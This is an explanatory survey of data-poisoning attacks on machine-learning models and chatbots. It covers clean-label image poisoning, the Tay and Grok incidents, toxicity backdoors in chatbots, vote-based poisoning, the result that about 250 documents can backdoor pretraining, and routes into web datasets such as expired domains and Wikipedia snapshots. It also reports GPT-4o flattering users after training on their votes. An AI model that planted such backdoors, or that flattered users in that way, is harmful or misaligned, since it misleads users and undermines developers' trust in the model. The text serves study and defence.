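Anyone who inspected the training set in the road-sign attack would find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Shafahi and colleagues avoided this weakness with clean-label poisoning, which alters photos but keeps their labels correct. An attacker could post such photos on the web and wait for a developer to collect and label them.

A network's earlier layers turn each photo into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer draws the boundary between classes using only these features. The attack works because two photos can have nearly the same features even when they look completely different to a person.

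Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify a particular photo of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes a photo of a dog and alters it so slightly that people still see the same dog, but the features the network extracts from it become almost the same as those of the fish photo. A labeller correctly marks it "dog". During training, the network has to move its boundary so that this photo falls on the dog side. The fish photo has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side too. The attacker does not alter the fish photo, and it does not need to be in the training set.

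Shafahi and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, using 900 photos of dogs and 900 of fish. They repeated the attack for 1,099 test photos, adding one poisoned photo to the training set each time. The network misclassified every targeted photo, giving the wrong class a typical probability of 99.6%. Its accuracy on the other photos started at 99.5% and fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

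The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training photos (1,801), so it could always fit the poisoned photo exactly. The researchers point out that this result is not generally possible. The attacker also needs to know how the network computes its features, which is realistic when a developer starts from a public model.

The attack became much harder when the researchers retrained all the layers of a network on CIFAR-10. A single poisoned photo failed because the earlier layers learned to give it features like those of other photos in its own class, which separated it from the target. With about 50 different poisoned photos, each blended with a faint copy of the target, the attack on a photo of a bird succeeded about 60% of the time. In these cases, the earlier layers made the target's features more like those of the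 class the attacker had chosen, while the boundary in the last layer hardly moved.

Both experiments started from a network already trained on clean data. *MetaPoison* later reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from random weights.

### Do these attacks work under ordinary conditions?

In a survey of 28 organisations, companies worried more about data poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites that survey and tests whether the published attacks justify the concern. It covers four clean-label attacks on image classifiers. Two target a single photo, and the first of these is the feature collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The second, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned photos. Zhu (2019) designed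 it, in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, for attackers who do not know the victim's network. The remaining two attacks plant backdoors.

The four attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time under conditions close to those of the original papers. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

Many of the changes were things developers already do. They commonly flip and crop photos at random during training to get more variety from the same dataset. Doing this and using a more common training algorithm cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Switching to a more widely used type of network cut the success rate of one backdoor attack from 69% to 18%. When the attacker did not know the type of network, three of the four attacks, including Zhu's, succeeded less than 20% of the time.

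The attacks on a single photo were also very specific to that photo. When the researchers flipped the target horizontally, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. Such an attack would be of little use to someone who wanted a camera to misidentify a car, because the camera will never take exactly the same picture twice. Some poisoned images that were meant to look natural were also easy to spot, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

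Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that set the same limits for every attack, so that comparisons would be fair. The attacker could poison 1% of the photos and alter each only slightly. The next table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 and includes two newer attacks on single photos.

| Attack | Last layer retrained, attacker knows the network | Last layer retrained, attacker does not know it | Whole network trained from scratch |
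|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the results in the last column are so low that ordinary classification errors could account for part of them. Witches' Brew is the exception. Its success rate of one in four is a serious threat if the attacker can try several targets. Against networks trained from scratch on a second dataset, TinyImageNet, Witches' Brew succeeded 32% of the time and the bullseye polytope 44%. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods posed no practical threat but that some recent ones did.

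The benchmark covers only attacks with correct labels and small alterations. These are much harder to carry out than the road-sign backdoor, in which the attacker could change labels and use a visible sticker, so the benchmark does not cast doubt on that backdoor.

Papers usually report the amount of poison as a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set, the success of the attacks rose or fell without a consistent pattern. Attacks tested at the same rate on datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. The absolute number of poisoned examples may also matter, and this question is especially important for large models.

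Five years later, Zhao and colleagues found in their 2025 survey that studies still used different datasets and different measures of success. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) put two representative attacks through the same tests but left clean-label poisoning, unbalanced classes and attackers with partial knowledge to future work. It also did not test whether the attacks would get past a developer who checks the data before training.

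The success of poisoning attacks also depends on test conditions in systems that look up documents before answering. An attacker can plant false documents in such a system's database without changing the model's weights. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that most of these attacks worked well on existing test datasets, but their success fell consistently as the database grew.

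An average success rate can also be misleading when some targets are much easier than others. A 26% success rate could mean that an attack has about a one-in-four chance against every photo, or that it nearly always works against a quarter of them and fails against the rest. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge an attack by the targets that are hardest to poison, because averages over random targets hide its limits. They also found that a model trained only on clean data can be used to predict how hard each test example is to poison. A developer could use these predictions to protect the most vulnerable examples first.

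## How did chatbots come to repeat hatred from their users?

In March 2016, Twitter users got a Microsoft chatbot called Tay to post racist and sexist messages by writing to it. They needed no access to Microsoft's computers or datasets. Microsoft has never published enough detail to show how much Tay learned, although people often cite the chatbot as a program that learned hatred from the public.

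### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company's head of research, Peter Lee, described it as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. His team expected it to improve by talking to more people. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) quotes a similar promise from Tay's website, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". In *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, Ingram (2016) called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning".

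Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account first parroted offensive messages and later generated its own. Lee apologised that Friday, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. He blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for this one. Engineers tried to stop the racist and sexist remarks, and Tay returned on 30 March, but Microsoft soon withdrew it again.

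Lee did not name the vulnerability, but the Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay and it would post whatever followed. This feature is the most common explanation for Tay's offensive posts, and it probably produced many of the worst ones. But copying a sentence on command involves no learning, so if every offensive post had come about this way, Tay would be an example of a badly chosen feature rather than corrupted training data.

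Some of Tay's posts were not copies of users' messages. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay answered that it was made up. Tay could have taken that answer from text that Microsoft had collected before the release rather than from the day's conversations. Microsoft also did not say how many accounts took part in the attack or how it knew that they had coordinated.

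Researchers have nevertheless treated it as a fact that Tay learned from its users. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) describe Tay as a chatbot that users poisoned through its training, but note that the incident provided little technical information. Their description fits what Microsoft promised about Tay, but nobody outside the company can check whether Tay's weights changed during its 16 hours online.

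### Three routes from users to a chatbot's replies

A chatbot built on a language model produces its reply from a probability distribution:

$$\text{reply} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \text{instructions},\ \text{conversation},\ \text{stored text})$$

The weights $\theta$ come from training. Everything to the right of the bar is text the model receives when it writes the reply. Users' words can affect the reply if they are part of the current conversation, if the program saves them and searches them later, or if they become training data that changes $\theta$.

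| Route | What users' words change | Who can see the effect | How developers undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The text the model is answering | People in that conversation | Change the instructions or start afresh |
| Stored conversation | A database or memory | One user, or everyone if the store is shared | Delete the entries |
| Retraining | The weights | Everyone | Restore older weights or train again |

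Only retraining makes users' words into training data, so data poisoning means this route.

Microsoft could have determined whether Tay's hateful answers came from the current conversation, from stored text, or from weights changed after the release. If a new account asks the same question in an empty conversation and still gets a hateful answer, the current conversation is not the cause. Repeating the question with the stored text removed, and then with the weights from before the release, would distinguish the other two causes. After Tay went offline, outsiders could no longer run even the first test.

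Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, shows how the second and third routes can overlap. It made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people, and the start-up Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, a few weeks after its release. The company had trained it on private messages that people had exchanged with partners and friends, most of whom had no idea that their messages would be used in a chatbot. It replied by choosing from a store of sentences that real people had written, so it could repeat hatred from ordinary private conversation without any trolls being involved.

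XiaoIce, which Microsoft released in China in 2014, had a much better reputation than Tay. Santa Clara University cites a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with it every day, often when they were lonely or had lost a job, and notes that some of the press called it "nicer" than Tay. Lee wrote that XiaoIce's success had led Microsoft to try something similar in the United States. The comparison suggests that users and setting matter as well as the software, but it is a loose one because the two bots used different languages and platforms and operated under different laws, and Microsoft did not say how much of their design was shared.

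### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed the posts to a cause other than learning from users, though they resembled Tay's.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model brought back some old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". As a result, Grok followed earlier posts in a thread even when they contained hate speech. xAI said it identified these lines by removing parts of the instructions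 and observing the effect. The update was live for 16 hours. According to the apology in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

On this account, users' hatred reached Grok's replies through the current conversation, without changing the model's weights. xAI's quick repair supports this explanation, since the company deleted the instructions and did not say it had retrained the model. Musk's comment the day after the posts, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", is also consistent with it.

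Copying the tone of a thread does not easily explain all the replies, since Engadget reports that some contained Nazi references nobody had prompted. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a different instruction, added the weekend before, that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on the day of the posts, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised instructions contained a similar line, now with a demand for "empirical evidence". If xAI is right about the cause, that line did little harm by itself. The company described its tests but gave no results that would settle the question.

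The instructions also contained no praise of Hitler. A model can only answer a request for bluntness with antisemitic text if it has learned what such text looks like. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told the broadcaster that he was not surprised, because companies first train these models on unfiltered online data. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PBS (2025) that Grok had learned partly from posts on X. A few days later, Musk blamed the pretrained model, writing in a post that he had spent hours on the instructions but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025).

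These explanations are compatible, because pretraining could make Grok able to produce hateful text while the instructions determined when it did. Nobody has shown that the users who provoked the posts on 8 July changed the model for anyone else, whereas the usual story about Tay is that its users did.

### What happens when a chatbot trains on its users

Experiments show more clearly than Tay does what trolls can achieve through training. Weeks and colleagues studied dialogue-based learning, in which developers regularly fine-tune a chatbot on its recent conversations. The developers train it only on what the users wrote, because learning from its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. So the bot learns to answer as its users would, including the hateful ones.

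The researchers attacked two chatbots. The first was a small language model with 140 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on about 13,000 everyday dialogues. The second was a version of BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, which Facebook had fine-tuned on dialogues chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality. For each chatbot, the researchers generated 24,000 conversations of ten turns. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and a bot trained on toxic Reddit comments played the attacker, writing abuse on each of its turns. The researchers then fine-tuned each chatbot on these conversations and counted how often it gave a toxic reply.

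| Conversations poisoned | Small chatbot, ordinary messages | Small chatbot, toxic messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

Abuse in one training conversation out of a hundred barely changed the bots' replies to polite messages. It affected replies to toxic messages much more, because abuse often followed abuse in the attacker's conversations, and the bots learned to continue the pattern. If a real chatbot learned this way, the trolls who provoked it would see far more hatred than anyone else, and their screenshots would make it look worse than it was for most users.

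The counts are probably too low because the program that detected toxic replies missed about a third of them in tests. BlenderBot did better on ordinary messages, which suggests that its carefully chosen dialogues gave some protection, but the two bots also differed in size and design.

The source of the abuse mattered too. At 30% poisoning, the small chatbot replied abusively to 22.0% of ordinary messages when the abuse came from the Reddit-trained bot, but to only 1.5% when the attacker drew toxic tweets at random from an existing dataset. Random insults rarely fit the conversation, so a model has less of a pattern to learn.

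Weeks and colleagues also planted backdoors. Their attacker wrote a harmless message containing a trigger word, then followed it with abuse. With 10% of conversations poisoned, the small chatbot gave toxic replies to 74.8% of ordinary messages that contained the trigger, but to only 1.3% of those that did not. The same attack had little effect on BlenderBot, which gave toxic replies to 2.2% of messages with the trigger even when 30% of conversations were poisoned. When the researchers carried out the attack with a bot whose insults were more repetitive, that rate rose to 99.5%. The repetition made the link between the trigger and the abuse easier to learn, though it would also make the poisoned conversations easier to find.

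Removing toxic messages before training worked well against an attacker who did not expect it. With 30% poisoning, a filter cut the small chatbot's rate of toxic replies to toxic messages from 60.5% to 5.9%. But the rate was 36.7% when the attacker used a standard program to replace words with synonyms until a similar filter no longer flagged the messages. A second filter, on the bot's replies, lowered it to 18.2%. A filter trained only on insults also misses threats and other kinds of abuse. *Optimus* (2025), a later paper on defending chatbots during fine-tuning, also counts replies that merely agree with a toxic message as toxic, though they may contain no offensive words.

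All of these conversations were artificial, and the models were small by today's standards. People say that users poisoned Tay through its training, but the experiments show only that such poisoning is possible.

### Telling helpful users from trolls

A filter that judges messages one at a time ignores who wrote them. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a user's other messages help to identify bad training data. They trained a classifier, rather than a chatbot, to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels that supposedly came from users.

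The messages were real, written by paid workers for an earlier project, but the trolls were simulated. Each experiment used only 200 training messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls. The typical troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. That is below the 50% limit for two classes, but 200 examples are too few for the errors to average out. The classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%.

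To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the training messages into several parts. They trained a model on all but one part and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. If the prediction differed from a user's label, they could drop that message. They could also drop everything from a user whose labels differed from the predictions too often, or combine the two rules. The next table shows the classifier's error rate under each policy.

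| What the trolls did | No filter | Drop messages | Drop users and messages | Perfect removal of trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Wrote only subtle unsafe messages and marked them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The combined rule did best in the first two rows. Dropping whole users without checking individual messages worked less well, with an error of 23% on the trolls who reversed labels, because even trolls gave some correct answers worth keeping. Perfect removal still left an error of 8% rather than 4%, because it also removed half the training data.

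The last row covers what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who write offensive messages without obvious swear words and label them all as safe. None of the filters helped against these trolls, and most made things worse. The training set had no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so it gave a model little evidence that the trolls' labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues consider this a realistic threat but did not solve it.

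They also looked at real conversations with BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the public in the United States in 2022, partly to collect material for improving it. Paid workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. That is about 13% of all messages, more than the 10% of conversations that gave Weeks and colleagues' bots a serious problem with toxic messages. The figures are not equivalent, because a rude message is milder than the abuse in that experiment, and rude users may not be rude throughout a conversation.

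On 527 of these messages, a method that considered the user's other messages again detected trolls better than one that judged each message alone. The method relies on trolls keeping the same account. Someone who opens a new account every few messages leaves no record to judge, and neither research team modelled this behaviour.

### How users' ratings made GPT-4o a flatterer

Many chatbots now learn from their users through ratings. A user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, and the company uses the votes in later training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the process for ChatGPT. After pretraining and fine-tuning, the model writes replies to many prompts. Reward signals score each reply on criteria such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring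 ones less likely.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that votes can favour agreeable replies.

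A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a reply's total reward combines a main score with a score for how much users like it:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on users' votes. In this invented example, an honest reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. With $w = 0$, the honest reply wins by 0.8 to 0.5. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply overtakes the honest one when $w$ passes about 0.43, even though the replies and users' opinions of them stay the same.

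Users voted for the answers they liked, so their votes accurately recorded their preferences but were a poor guide to which answers were good. Removing trolls and other dishonest voters would not have solved the problem. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the votes. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it did not publish a test with the vote signal removed. The company said that stored memories of a user made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that they did so broadly. A flattering reply could therefore result from both the model's weights, which were the same for everyone, and the user's own history.

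OpenAI had not caught the problem in its tests before the release. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company released it anyway. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the user numbers look good.

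Users also rate only a small, unrepresentative share of a chatbot's replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained models to earn more "Love" reactions. In live tests, two versions raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7% and 28%. The small absolute increases imply an original rate of about one reaction per 1,000 replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. A model trained on such reactions learns mostly from emotional conversations, and anyone who reacts often has an outsized influence.

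### Can one user's votes change a model for everyone?

A user who can only vote on replies cannot write a training example, because the model writes the replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. In it, an attacker tries to make the model present an invented animal, the wag, as real. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and answer either that the wag is an African animal that likes apples or that no such species is known. The attacker then upvotes the reply if it gives the first answer and downvotes it if it gives the second.

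The coin flip keeps the probability of the false answer near one half. The false answer has to appear before anyone can vote for it, but a vote changes little if the model was already certain to give that answer. In a test of this first step, GPT-5 gave the requested false answer 43% of the time, but the researchers did not train it on the votes. They carried out the full attack on Zephyr-7B, a much smaller open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results with another model of similar size.

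The researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attacker. They then asked it about the wag without mentioning a coin and had it choose between the true and false statements. It chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. This rose to 65% when the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to each coin-flip prompt. With false financial news, such as a sudden fall in share prices, the model chose the false statement 80.7% of the time, although it had already done so 34% of the time before the attack. Its score on a short general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

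The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 rated replies, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the wag and the financial news. Even with 5,000 poisoned replies out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers repeated the falsehood. The exception was computer code, where 60% of the programs the model wrote after the attack with 200 votes switched off a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily make a model favour something it can already do than teach it a new fact.

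The result also depended on how the developer used the votes. The main experiments used KTO, which trains directly on single upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which compares a preferred reply with a rejected one, the model chose the false statement in 11% of forced choices and wrote it in 5% of its own answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, but these rates are far below the 51% and 65% for KTO.

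The word "hypnosis" in the title therefore overstates the experiments' results for facts, but the result for insecure code is more worrying. One determined person could cast hundreds of votes. Hillel and colleagues could not test whether those votes would affect a commercial chatbot, so this remains unknown. Companies may discard repetitive prompts or limit each account's influence.

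## How much poison does a large model need, and can it reach the training data?

Experiments published in 2025 suggest that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to produce some behaviours in a large language model, and that their share of the training data hardly matters. A larger training set may therefore not make a model harder to poison in these ways. If attackers did need a fixed share, such as the 1% of training photos they could poison in the benchmark for image classifiers, they would need billions of tokens for a large language model, more than one attacker could easily write and spread.

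### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used the older assumption and gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or a billion in every trillion. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, including the poison, and then fine-tuned them into chatbots on clean data.

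The researchers tested four attacks, each on its own set of models. Three planted a backdoor. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model was supposed to write gibberish, repeat the whole prompt (which could expose private instructions), or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model give every user the same biased or false answer, such as that one company's printers are better than another's. All except the backdoor for harmful requests still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning.

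The gibberish backdoor was the most effective. After fine-tuning, some of the poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to every prompt that contained the trigger, while their other replies looked normal. The attack still clearly worked when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

All these models trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% was always a million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the poison's share of the text or its absolute amount mattered.

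Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. Larger models normally train on more text, and a common guideline is 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers followed this guideline for models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

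They used the gibberish backdoor because they could measure it without fine-tuning the models first. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. To detect gibberish in a model's output, they calculated its perplexity, which is the loss expressed on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{average loss per token}}$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.01, the average loss is about 4.6 and the perplexity is 100. Gibberish has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

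With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size and every amount of clean text. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model, that is

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

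The next table compares this share across the four sizes. Its last column shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach a share of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
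| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, the older assumption overstated the poison needed by a factor of about 600. But the two studies agree fairly well on the amount of text. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens, which is between the 100,000 and one million tokens that Zhang and colleagues tried at their two lowest rates.

### Why doesn't clean text dilute the poison?

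The table of counts that an ideal language model would follow suggests that adding clean text doesn't weaken the poison. If the trigger appears only in the 250 poisoned documents, gibberish follows it 250 times out of 250, so the ideal model gives gibberish a probability of 1. Adding 200 billion tokens of text without the trigger changes neither count.

Dilution would matter more for a claim that clean documents also discuss. If 250 pages give a false date for a battle and 10,000 give the true one, the ideal prediction assigns the false date a probability of 2.4%.

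One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, although by the same reasoning one should be enough. Real training moves the weights in small steps, so it takes repeated exposure to the poison to change a model's behaviour. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset any dilution.

The researchers tested this further with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they continued pretraining a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0.1% to 5% poisoned data. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. When the researchers packed many of these examples into the same batch, the attack required more of them in total, perhaps because fewer training steps then included poisoned data.

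Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

### What the 250 documents do not establish

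The number 250 applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which requires no understanding. A more complex behaviour might require more examples or a more capable model. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

Their largest model is also modest in size. BLOOM, from 2022, had more than 13 times as many parameters. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant while the training set grew about twentyfold, so a sudden change at larger sizes is unlikely. But nobody has published the same test on a model as large as BLOOM.

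Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. After planting the language switch, the researchers continued pretraining without poison for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger gradually worked less often. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread throughout pretraining, so some would come near the end, with little clean text after them.

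False medical advice is harder to notice than the gibberish a trigger produces. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the benchmarks commonly used to test medical language models. These benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so they may contain few questions about the subject of the planted falsehoods.

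That share is tiny, though about six times as large as the poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. A fixed number of documents may not be enough to teach a model medical falsehoods at every training set size, because larger collections also contain more correct medical text.

### How poisoned material can get into a dataset

All of these researchers put the poison into the training set themselves, but an outside attacker has to get it there through the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do that.

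The first affects large image collections such as LAION. Their maintainers usually publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures, partly because of storage costs and copyright. Developers download the pictures later, sometimes after several years. By then some of the websites no longer exist, and anyone who buys an expired domain can choose what image appears at the old address. The researchers calculated that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

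They bought a few of these domains and, without serving any images, checked whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They left the captions unchanged, because the owner of a domain cannot edit the published list. A CLIP-style model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

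The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before it is copied. Developers usually train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, which are made on a public schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit stays in any copy made before they remove it. The researchers conservatively estimated that an attacker could change 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. They didn't poison any public dataset or copy of Wikipedia.

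Some of these weaknesses have since been reduced. The researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. They also notified Wikipedia and recommended copying articles in a random order or waiting before including recent edits. But three large image-and-text datasets released after the first version of their paper lacked the fingerprints.

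Whether an attack through Wikipedia looks feasible depends on whether the poison is measured as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% estimate to argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a training set. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their dataset, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be nearly 0.3% of the whole. In Dolma 3, a more recent public dataset, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%, far below the 0.1% they assumed. But Wikipedia has millions of articles, so 6.5% of it is still many thousands of documents, compared with the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed.

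### Could comments on ordinary websites be enough?

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, where an attacker cannot edit the articles but can often leave a comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would reach a training set. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many datasets.

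The researchers divided the process into three steps. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 archived pages and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of those pages with their own text and ran a program that extracts the main text from a page. The planted comment was still there in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied the filters that the makers of Dolma 3 use to remove pages that are badly formed, not in English or of low quality, and 5.5% of the pages survived. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is the product of the three figures:

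$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

Most of these attempts would fail immediately because only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section. That is a lot of commenting for one person but not for a program, and spammers already post comments automatically.

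The filters were not designed to detect poison, and pages with real comments passed them 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments. Online advertisements also put outside text on many websites, but they could not carry poison into the training data because Common Crawl stores pages without the ad text.

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia. The comparison is a little misleading because the 0.13% is the chance that one attempt succeeds. It would correspond to a similar share of the data only if the attacker tried every page in the archive.

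The estimate of 190,000 pages may also be too low. Some websites require an account, hold comments for review or block automated posting, and the researchers could not see these protections in the archived pages. To avoid harming real websites, they tested posting only on copies they ran themselves. Companies that build commercial models may also use different crawlers and filters.

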